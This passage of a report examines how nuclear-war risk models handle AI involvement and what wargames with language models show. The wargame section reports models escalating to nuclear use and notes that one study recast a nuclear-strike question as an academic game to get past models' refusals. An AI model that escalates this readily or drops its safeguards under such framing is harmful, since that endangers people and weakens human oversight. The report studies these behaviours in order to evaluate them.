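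|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles aimed at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Land-based missiles aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Submarine missiles fired from near the United States | 3 minutes | 40% | 16% |
| Submarine missiles fired from near Russia | None | 100% | 100% |

In an average crisis, each country would have about eight alarms at the lowest level. Nearly all the danger comes from those that look like an attack from a nearby submarine. Nobody knows what share of alarms would look like this, so the model varies it from 0% to 100%. In the model, keeping each country's submarines far from the other's coast cuts the median crisis-only risk from 0.3% to 0.03% a year. Faster software would help with the other alarms, but not with the submarine alarms, because they leave no time to use it.

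### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

Baum and colleagues wanted a model that covered every route to nuclear war, for any pair of states. Its main equation has two branches:

λ(war) = λ(T) × P(T) + λ(F) × P(F)

In the first branch, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but feels threatened enough to strike first. λ(T) is the rate of such threats, and P(T) is the chance that one leads to a strike. The other branch covers false beliefs that a nuclear attack has begun and the chance that one leads a state to "retaliate".

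The first branch has six scenarios. The trigger can be a war that a nuclear power fights directly, a proxy war or a crisis short of war, and each can escalate on purpose or by accident. The false-belief branch has eight scenarios. Four start with a real nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war, such as an accident or terrorism. The other four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events like the Norwegian rocket, human error or faulty technology.

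Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some had trivial causes. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at an air defence site in Minnesota. The wrong klaxon then sounded at a base in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. In 1960, a new radar system in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack.

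The paper gives no estimate of the risk, because filling in the rates and probabilities would take "considerable guesswork" and the result would probably be badly wrong. An estimate would require judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. The paper cites one study that finds many narrow escapes since 1945 and another that finds none. It identifies no incidents at all for two of the scenarios: an accidental explosion on foreign soil and accidental escalation from a proxy war.

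### Where a machine would enter

All three models predate the promises of 2022 to 2024, so their assumptions could not have been based on those promises. In each model, a person decides whether to launch.

| Model | Where people decide | What changes if software advises them | What changes if a machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Within P₂ and P₃ | P₂ and P₃, in either direction | What Kennedy's circle said about the odds no longer supports P₂ |
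| Barrett and colleagues | Officers pass alarms on (P₁ and P₂), and a leader launches (P₃), within a time limit | The alarm rate, *w*, *y* and all three chances | P₃ becomes the chance that the machine acts on a false alarm |
| Baum and colleagues | Within P(T) and P(F) | Mainly λ(F) and P(F) | P(T) and P(F) if the state has delegated the decision; otherwise the model may need a new scenario |

Barrett and colleagues exclude launches that leaders did not direct, so their model leaves out a machine that fires against its government's wishes. Baum and colleagues likewise do not count an unauthorised or accidental explosion as nuclear war unless it leads to nuclear war between states. In their scenario for faulty technology, the machine gives a false warning and people respond to it. The AI Frontiers essay claims that AI will not start a nuclear war, which comes close to assigning zero probability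 to the missing scenario, in which the machine itself fires.

Delegation is easier to represent. In the calm-time calculation, a machine that fired on every false alarm that now reaches a leader would raise the risk from 0.9% to 2.6% a year. The increase is only threefold because the leader in the model already launches in response to a third of these alarms. A modeller who believed the leader would reject 99 out of 100 false alarms would get a hundredfold increase from the same change. The estimated benefit of human control therefore depends on how often the modeller expects the leader to reject a false alarm.

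Software that only advises is harder to represent because it affects several inputs at once. If a new system halved the number of serious false alarms from now on, the past record would not change, so the calm-time risk would also halve, to 0.44% a year. But too much trust in the system could cancel the gain, as in the earlier example of warning crews.

The past record might also stop being relevant. Barrett and colleagues class Petrov's alarm as one that reached the second level and went no further, so his doubt is one of the human judgments behind the assumption that only 1.5% of serious alarms reach a leader. If software took over his job, the 1.5% would no longer describe the system in use.

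### Learning from wars that did not happen

Modellers can't easily tell a good estimate from a bad one because they have no nuclear war to check it against. Barrett and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of inadvertent nuclear war was below about 8%, given 37 years without one. Extending the record to 51 years, as of 2026, lowers that limit to about 6%. Much lower risks also fit the record. The chance of getting through those first 37 years would have been 48% if the risk were 2% a year, and 99% if it were 0.02%. Baum and colleagues add that the absence of war may reassure people more than it should, since a large enough war would have left nobody to study the problem.

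Hellman replies that near misses contain information too. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. An analyst who looked only at crashes would have missed the danger before then, but Concorde tyres had already failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank.

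The argument for studying near misses is good, but a near miss in a crisis is much harder to count than a burst tyre. Hellman suggests there was around a 25% chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in October 1962, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. But Baum and colleagues cite an interview in which the submarine's communications officer said the crew were never close to firing it on purpose, which, if true, would make Hellman's figure far too high.

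Modelers can also ask experts. Barrett and colleagues used a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism. The most common answer was a 5% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, but answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design pushed the answers up.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both annual figures are within Hellman's original range, although he considered only Cuba. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the experts had the same history to go on as the modellers. *Reflections*, a chapter from the Johns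 Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that no method of estimating the likelihood of nuclear use is "a silver bullet" and recommends combining them.

### When dangers come together

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo to surface. A model that treats such events as unrelated will understate how often they happen together. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms occur at random and that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, though they acknowledge terrorists might.

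Multiplying the average rate of dangerous events by the average chance that one leads to war underestimates the risk if both are higher in the same years. In an invented example, half of all years are calm, with 0.1 dangerous events a year and a 1% chance that each leads to war. The other half are tense, with 0.3 events a year and a 3% chance. The average risk is (0.001 + 0.009) / 2 = 0.005 a year, but multiplying the average rate of 0.2 by the average chance of 2% gives 0.004, which is a fifth too low.

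These models partly account for crises being more dangerous than ordinary days. Hellman does so by defining P₂ as the chance of nuclear use given a crisis. Barrett and colleagues use separate chances for calm periods and crises. Baum and colleagues say that tension raises all four terms of their equation, but they leave the size of the effect to later research.

### Old data and new doctrines

The false-alarm counts in the 2013 model were 30 years old when it appeared, and NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. The researchers assumed that the rates had stayed about the same. They also had to guess at doctrine, which governments may deliberately keep unclear to rivals. In their model, both countries require evidence from two types of sensor before firing in calm times, but from only one in a crisis.

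Hellman uses a constant rate, even though he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, which would make it over 75 times as dangerous as an average month. He defends the constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for a long-run average, but of little use for estimating the risk this year.

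Hellman raised his own estimate of the annual risk after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before the invasion to playing nuclear Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1% to 17% a year. Even at 17%, the world had a 58% chance of getting through the first three years of the war without a nuclear war, so the fact that none occurred is only weak evidence against his estimate.

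A model can include a change of doctrine if the modeller knows what changed. Barrett and colleagues tested a proposal for both countries to keep their forces at a lower state of alert half of the time, without revealing when. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% a year. Baum (2018) argues in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that decisions about alert levels need numbers because they trade one risk against another. High alert may deter an attack, but it makes a launch by mistake more likely. The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues covers only launches by mistake. Its estimate that the risk falls by about half also follows almost directly from the assumption that a country on lowered alert would never respond to a false alarm. A government that could restore full alert within minutes would therefore gain less from the policy than the model suggests.

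## What do wargames with language models show about escalation?

When researchers put language models in charge of countries in imaginary crises, the models often threaten to use nuclear weapons and sometimes use them. How often they do so depends heavily on the game's design. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in nearly every run of one study but chose to use them in under 2% of its answers in another. The games can show how a particular system behaves in a particular set-up, but not how likely a government is to hand a decision to such a system.

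### Twenty-one simulated crises

In the best-known of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

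On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models did not see these values. The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its 14 appearances. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

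| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this probably overstates how often a model fired a nuclear weapon. The count covers every action at 450 or higher, which appears to include the threats at 850 and 950. A model that jumped from conventional war to a threat against cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. The 14% for GPT-5.2 also needs a correction, because both of its strategic wars came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Gemini was the only model that chose strategic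 war.

Even with these corrections, the models treated nuclear weapons as usable. None chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, so these moves usually failed as threats.

The scoring may explain much of this. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the action with the higher value, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The threats at 850 and 950 counted for much less until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The models did not see these values, but they could see the territory change. A player trying to win under these rules has good reason to escalate further than its opponent and almost no reason to make a concession.

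GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

That warning seems right, but the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the briefing said that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. In another game, a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, nobody threatened either country's survival. GPT-5.2 still reached at least 450 both times it played, which suggests that a deadline and a winner-takes-all prize can be enough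 without such a threat.

### One model, very different rates

Two later studies included GPT-5.2 but gave it a different task. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move of a board game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected it to win. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran three versions, with the country losing, level or already winning, in four languages and 30 times each.

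*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, written by international relations experts. The models did not play against an opponent, and there was no winner. Of the scenarios, 76 were about escalation. In those, a model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

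| Set-up | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Touchent: one move, and a launch guarantees victory | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version and language |
| Payne: a long game with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Payne: a long game without a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues: one choice, and nobody wins or loses | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

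DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, showed a similar pattern to GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 83% of Touchent's runs but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, where even a low rate per decision can add up because the players have many chances to escalate. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 46% of games would include at least one use.

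In the benchmark, the models chose nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, with threats making up 8% to 22% of their answers about escalation. Jensen and colleagues worry that if advisory software suggests nuclear threats this readily, such threats could seem more normal.

### What changes the results

Researchers disagree about whether escalation comes mainly from the models or from the games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The AI players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

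League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the first two versions could have stayed calmer than his games because of the players' goals or because of how they chose moves. To separate these explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying both the goals and the way players choose moves, which would cost little.

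Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length, but say much less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from the training texts. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may have learned from these texts how a leader who has to win is supposed to act, and the game's instructions then give it the goal of winning.

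Small changes in wording can matter as much as the goal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the country that was already winning in Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%, although the instruction contained no information about the crisis. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Language made no consistent difference to five of the other models, most of which launched in nearly every run in any language.

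Models' answers also depend on which country they advise. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models on average chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Such answers are poor evidence of whether China would keep the promise, because the model has partly copied it into its prediction.

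The larger studies do not cover the newest models. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested some later ones and found a similar effect of nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered a strike on China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never ordered one on the United States in 12 runs as China. He did not find this effect in Claude Opus 5.5, which is from the same company and generation.

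The list of options seems to matter less, at least in the benchmark. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, they mostly used it to combine listed options or attach conditions to them rather than propose something new. This check does not cover longer games, in which a model free to write its own proposals could negotiate over several turns.

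Models often give different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions in the benchmark, and on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single striking answer is therefore very weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

None of these games has real stakes. Games with human players don't either, but people know what a nuclear war would mean for them, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The lack of stakes also affects whether a model plays. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This framing removed one of the models' safeguards. His launch rates therefore don't show what the models would do with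 that safeguard in place, though a military could also remove it, by accident or on purpose.

### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) is one of two earlier studies that started much of this debate. In its simulations, language models ran invented countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated in some form, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers found the escalation hard to predict.

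The other study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with experts, which most later studies do not. It had 214 human players with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. Over two moves, the players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

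GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other, even when instructed to argue.

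AI companies have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so the 2024 percentages are out of date. Later studies also use better methods. Payne's players remember earlier turns and can bluff, and Jensen and colleagues use real countries, shuffle the options and repeat every question. But neither study had human players face the same decisions, so it is unclear whether current models are more aggressive than experts would be in those scenarios, or whether the scenarios would push anyone towards escalation.

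RUSI's more recent *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also contrasts with the fear of runaway escalation. It describes AI-run simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

### Games in which people choose the machine's role

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes a wargame with human players and no language models. The players commanded forces in an imagined conflict in East Asia, where many weapons could act autonomously. The forces differed in whether people or machines made the decisions, and in whether the people were on the battlefield or far away. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had.

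The second finding concerns delegation itself. In the language-model games, the designers set the machine's role before the first turn. RAND's players could decide how much to delegate during the crisis, and some used that decision as a signal to the enemy. This was one game, and RAND treated its findings as tentative. It shows a reason for delegating in a crisis, but not how often real governments would act on it.

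CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which draws on crisis games with experienced human players, predicts that the balance of AI capabilities will have little effect on the perceived risk of escalation but a larger effect on the choice of targets. States would want to disrupt a rival's algorithms without blinding it so completely that they trigger an automated "dead hand".

### Why a share of games is not a yearly risk

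A wargame with a language model estimates what the model would do if given the decision, or what it would recommend if asked. These are conditional probabilities, and the yearly risk of escalation also depends on how often crises occur and how often governments delegate decisions to models.

If a machine uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time, the earlier invented figures of 0.2 serious crises a year and a 2% chance of delegation give a yearly risk by this route of 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0038, or about one in 260. If the chance of delegation is 0.02%, the risk falls to about one in 26,000, even though the machine is just as aggressive. Payne's tournament provides no information about how often crises occur or how likely delegation is.

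Payne's 95% would also be a poor choice for the third number, even if every case involved a weapon actually being fired. It is the share of games in which at least one of two language models reached the threshold, while a government that delegated to a model might face human opponents. Payne also began every game in a severe crisis and chose the scenarios to test theories, not to match how often each kind of crisis happens. And a military would probably give its system different instructions, data and safeguards from those in these experiments.

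To model software that only advises, a modeller would need to know how likely a leader is to follow the advice. A game played entirely by language models can't provide this, because no human leader takes part. Jensen and colleagues mention that seven nuclear-armed states have promised human control "in some form". This looser count adds Russia, India and Pakistan to the four states discussed earlier. Their experiment does not test any of those promises.

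### What the games are good for

These games are most useful for comparing systems before anyone relies on them. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. The answers differed significantly in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. A buyer would need to test more than one kind of decision. Claude, for example, never chose nuclear use in these scenarios, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than most of the other models. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

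Games can also expose failures that ordinary tests miss, such as GPT-5.2's change of behaviour in the games with deadlines, and developers can use them to test remedies. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two changes that require little expertise reduced escalation in a 14-day game. The test used only one small model without safety training, so the result may not carry over to other models.

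Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, would use open-ended games to stress-test a system but not to prove that it is safe. He points out that in some games a model also decides what happens after each move. The model can then create the escalation that the game is supposed to measure.

A third use is to test whether a human reviewer changes the outcome, which requires people in the game as well as machines. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against a Russian team run by an off-the-shelf AI system in an imaginary Arctic crisis. That game tested whether the system was a credible opponent. A test of human review would need the AI to advise the human players, as it does in the experiments on automation bias.

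Researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of officers and randomly assign them to receive no advice, advice from a model, or the same advice attributed to a human analyst. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear strike in 20% of cases, teams without advice order one in 5%, and teams with the model's advice order one in 8%. Letting the model decide would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. With human review it rose by 3, so the reviewers prevented four fifths of the increase. If the teams with the model's advice ordered a strike in 19% of cases, the reviewers would have prevented almost none of it. Comparing the two advised groups would show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general.

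A standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 1,000 teams in each group to reliably tell a 5% rate of nuclear strikes from an 8% rate, and Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. A realistic experiment would therefore have to measure something more common, such as whether a team raises the alert level or asks to see the evidence behind the machine's advice.

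## Can a promise of human control justify a number in a model?

A promise of human control can't justify a number by itself. It can lend one weak support if the modeller also has evidence about how the state would behave in a crisis and how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Anyone who moves from a promise to a number is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The promise covers the event in the model.
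2. The state will comply in a crisis.
3. The person in charge will have effective control.
4. Therefore the parameter has a certain value, such as zero.

### What the promise covers

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023), a study that Congress ordered, lists seven classes of events that could lead to nuclear war: preventive, pre-emptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. A promise that a person will decide on nuclear use has almost no bearing on the first four, because a person makes the decision in all of them. A leader strikes a rival who is growing stronger, strikes because an attack seems imminent, escalates a war already under way, or enters a war that a third party provoked.

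In a misinformed launch, a leader acts on false information. The Lima statement doesn't cover this kind of launch, but the 2022 wording might. The promises apply most directly to accidental and unauthorised launches, and only to those carried out by a machine. A modeller who cites the Lima statement to lower an estimate of the total risk of nuclear war is therefore applying it to many events it doesn't cover.

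States do not agree on what "human control" means, so two governments could make and keep the same promise yet run their forces quite differently.

### Compliance and effective control

The historical record doesn't provide a usable compliance rate, so a modeller has to consider states' motives. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems look most attractive to a state that fears it couldn't retaliate without them. Compliance is therefore least certain when a state has that fear.

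A state can also keep its promise of human control and still launch by mistake, because the person in charge may approve a machine's wrong recommendation, as a Patriot crew did in 2003.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to plain "human control" because they focus attention on what the person is supposed to do. That focus is useful for modellers too, although these phrases are also vague. A modeller needs to know the chance that a particular person, with a given amount of time and particular evidence, would reject a false recommendation.

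### A formula for the two ways to fail

Three probabilities are enough for a simple model of a crisis:

- *a* is the chance that a machine falsely judges that the state should launch.
- *c* is the compliance probability, the chance that the state keeps a person in charge of the decision during the crisis.
- *r* is the chance that this person approves the false judgment.

A wrongful launch can happen in two ways. If the state complies, the machine has to be wrong and the person has to approve, which has a probability of *a* × *c* × *r*. If the state has delegated the decision, the machine only has to be wrong, which has a probability of *a* × (1 − *c*). Adding the two gives:

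P(wrongful launch | crisis) = a[cr + (1 − c)]

The formula assumes that a delegated system always acts on its judgment, but a real one might malfunction or, like Perimeter, wait for a further condition. It also assumes that the machine is equally likely to be wrong whether or not a person reviews its judgment. It leaves out wrongful launches that don't begin with a machine's mistake.

With the invented values *a* = 0.01, *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.1, the result is 0.01 × (0.095 + 0.05) = 0.00145, or about one wrongful launch in 690 crises. If the modeller assumes that the state is certain to comply and that the person never approves a false judgment, *c* = 1, *r* = 0 and the result is zero.

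About two thirds of the 0.00145 risk comes from cases in which the state keeps its promise and the person approves a false judgment. Perfect compliance alone would lower the risk only to 0.001. To reach zero, the modeller also has to assume that nobody ever approves a false judgment, which no government has promised.

The table keeps *a* at 0.01 and gives the number of wrongful launches per 10,000 crises.

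| Chance that the state complies | Person approves half of false judgments | Person approves one in ten | Person approves one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65 | 37 | 31 |
| 95% | 53 | 15 | 6 |
| 99% | 51 | 11 | 2 |

The results range from 0.0065 to about 0.0002, a 33-fold difference. Compliance matters much more when the people reviewing the judgments are good at rejecting false ones. Raising compliance from 70% to 99% prevents only about a fifth of the wrongful launches if they approve half of the false judgments, but more than nine tenths if they approve one in 100.

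Another number in the model may already include some of this risk. In the earlier two-step example, human leaders ordered nuclear use in one crisis out of 100. That figure could include cases in which leaders acted on a machine's false warning. If it does, the modeller should add only the 0.0005 that comes from delegation.

Average values can mislead here, as in the earlier example of calm and tense years, because a state is most likely to abandon its promise in the crises where false judgments are most likely. Suppose nine crises in ten are mild, with *c* = 0.99 and *a* = 0.005, and the tenth is severe, with *c* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.055. The averages of *c* and *a* are still about 0.95 and 0.01. But with *r* still at 0.1, the average risk is 0.003 per crisis, about twice the earlier result, and more than four fifths of it comes from the severe crises.

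### How much a statement proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a promise should change a modeller's belief in compliance. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states would keep a person in charge during a crisis and 20 would not. A promise is easy to make, so 90% of the first group and 70% of the second make one. Of the 86 states that promise, 72 would comply and 14 would not, so the compliant share is 72/86, or about 84%. The promise therefore raises the modeller's belief from 80% to 84%. With *a* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the estimated risk falls from 0.0028 to 0.0025.

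These percentages are invented too, but the effect is small whenever the two groups are almost equally willing to make the statement, and there is no effect if they are equally willing.

Repeating the promise adds even less. A government that has already made the promise will probably repeat it regardless of its plans, so a modeller shouldn't raise the estimate each time an official does so.

Silence can be more informative than a promise. In the same example, only eight of the 14 states that make no promise (57%) would comply. This doesn't justify lowering the compliance estimate for every silent state by as much, because a state such as Israel has an obvious reason for silence that has little to do with machines.

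Actions that a cheating state would be reluctant to take are much better evidence of compliance than promises. Suppose that 80 of 100 states are compliant, and that 60% of them, but only 5% of the others, wire their launch keys so that bypassing them would take months, and let outsiders confirm it. Then 48 compliant states and one non-compliant state do so, and belief that such a state is compliant rises from 80% to 98%. However, it is hard to find actions of this kind that outsiders can confirm.

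### Why the entry should not be zero

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why an argument that something is impossible doesn't make its probability zero. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the assessment's own reasoning A is right. "Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. One in 1,000 may even be too low for the chance of a flaw. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1%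 and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals.

The formula for a wrongful launch has the same structure. Suppose a modeller believes people would catch every false judgment, but is only 95% sure the state will keep them in charge. With *a* = 0.01, the risk is 0 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 crises, and all of it comes from the modeller's doubt about the promise.

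Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty might lower an ordinary probability estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate that starts at or near zero has little or no room to fall. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. The two main reasons to expect human control, promises and leaders' self-interest, are not independent. A leader who expects to die in a first strike has both a motive to break the promise and a reason to want an automatic response.

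The US Department of Defense has not assumed that the chance of an inadvertent launch is zero, even for its own weapons. Its *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) describes analyses of how human actions, component failures or combinations of them could cause such a launch, and states that the chance "may not be completely eliminated". The analysts could examine the weapon's design, so someone modelling another country's forces from public statements has far less reason to be certain.

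A modeller still can't include every conceivable route to war. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about how societies should respond to warnings of catastrophe, considers the related worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm would forbid almost everything. It argues that this worry doesn't apply when the estimated probabilities are far from tiny. A modeller can reasonably leave out a route if they have shown that its probability is too small to change the answer. In the example above, delegation adds a twentieth to the one in 100 chance that a leader orders nuclear use, which is small but not negligible.

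### Three ways to treat the promise

Some modellers could treat a promise as a condition and report the risk if it is kept. They would set *c* to 1 and get *a* × *r*, without claiming to know whether the state will comply. This is honest and suits policy questions. If the person approves one false judgment in ten, a kept promise leaves a tenth of the risk of full delegation, whatever the value of *a*. The National Academies concluded that comparisons of risk may be more useful to decision makers than absolute figures. However, people who quote the result may leave out the condition that the promise is kept.

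Others would treat the promise as weak evidence and estimate a range. The best argument for this is that governments have to decide on alert levels and arms purchases anyway, and every choice reflects some view of the risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when a choice can't be avoided, imprecise and contested expert judgments are the only option.

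Such estimates can be rough. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the path from smaller wars to a war between great powers into several rates, then judges in words such as "somewhat likely" whether AI would raise or lower them. It also warns that the Cold War's base rate of zero does not reflect low risk. The record of no machine launches does not reflect low risk either, because states have rarely, if ever, given a machine the authority to launch.

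A third group would refuse to give numbers at all, because they would see this as a case of deep uncertainty, in which analysts can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. The compliance probability depends on what a leader intends, unlike the failure rate of a valve, and the leader will react to what rivals do, including how far they trust the promise. The National Academies' committee stressed difficulties of this kind and found the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear". A government may learn no more from a range that covers several orders of magnitude than from a sentence, even though the range looks more scientific.

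This is a persuasive argument against estimating a single total. It is weaker against estimating the parts, because a model that leaves out delegation as unmeasurable gives the same answer as one that enters zero. The committee's list of methods includes a compromise, starting with extreme bounds on a probability and narrowing them step by step. The formula gives one such bound, because the result can't exceed *a*, whatever *c* and *r* are. A military that tested its software well enough to establish an upper bound on the probability of false judgments in a crisis would also have an upper bound on the probability of this route to war, without relying on anyone's promise.

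### A safety limit instead of a promise

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes focusing less on whether a person is present and more on how safe the whole system is. States would agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and would then set a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example less than one in 10 million a year.

The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features, such as backup systems, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach using the example of a skydiver's parachute. A rule could require that it open above 5,000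 feet and let the designer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

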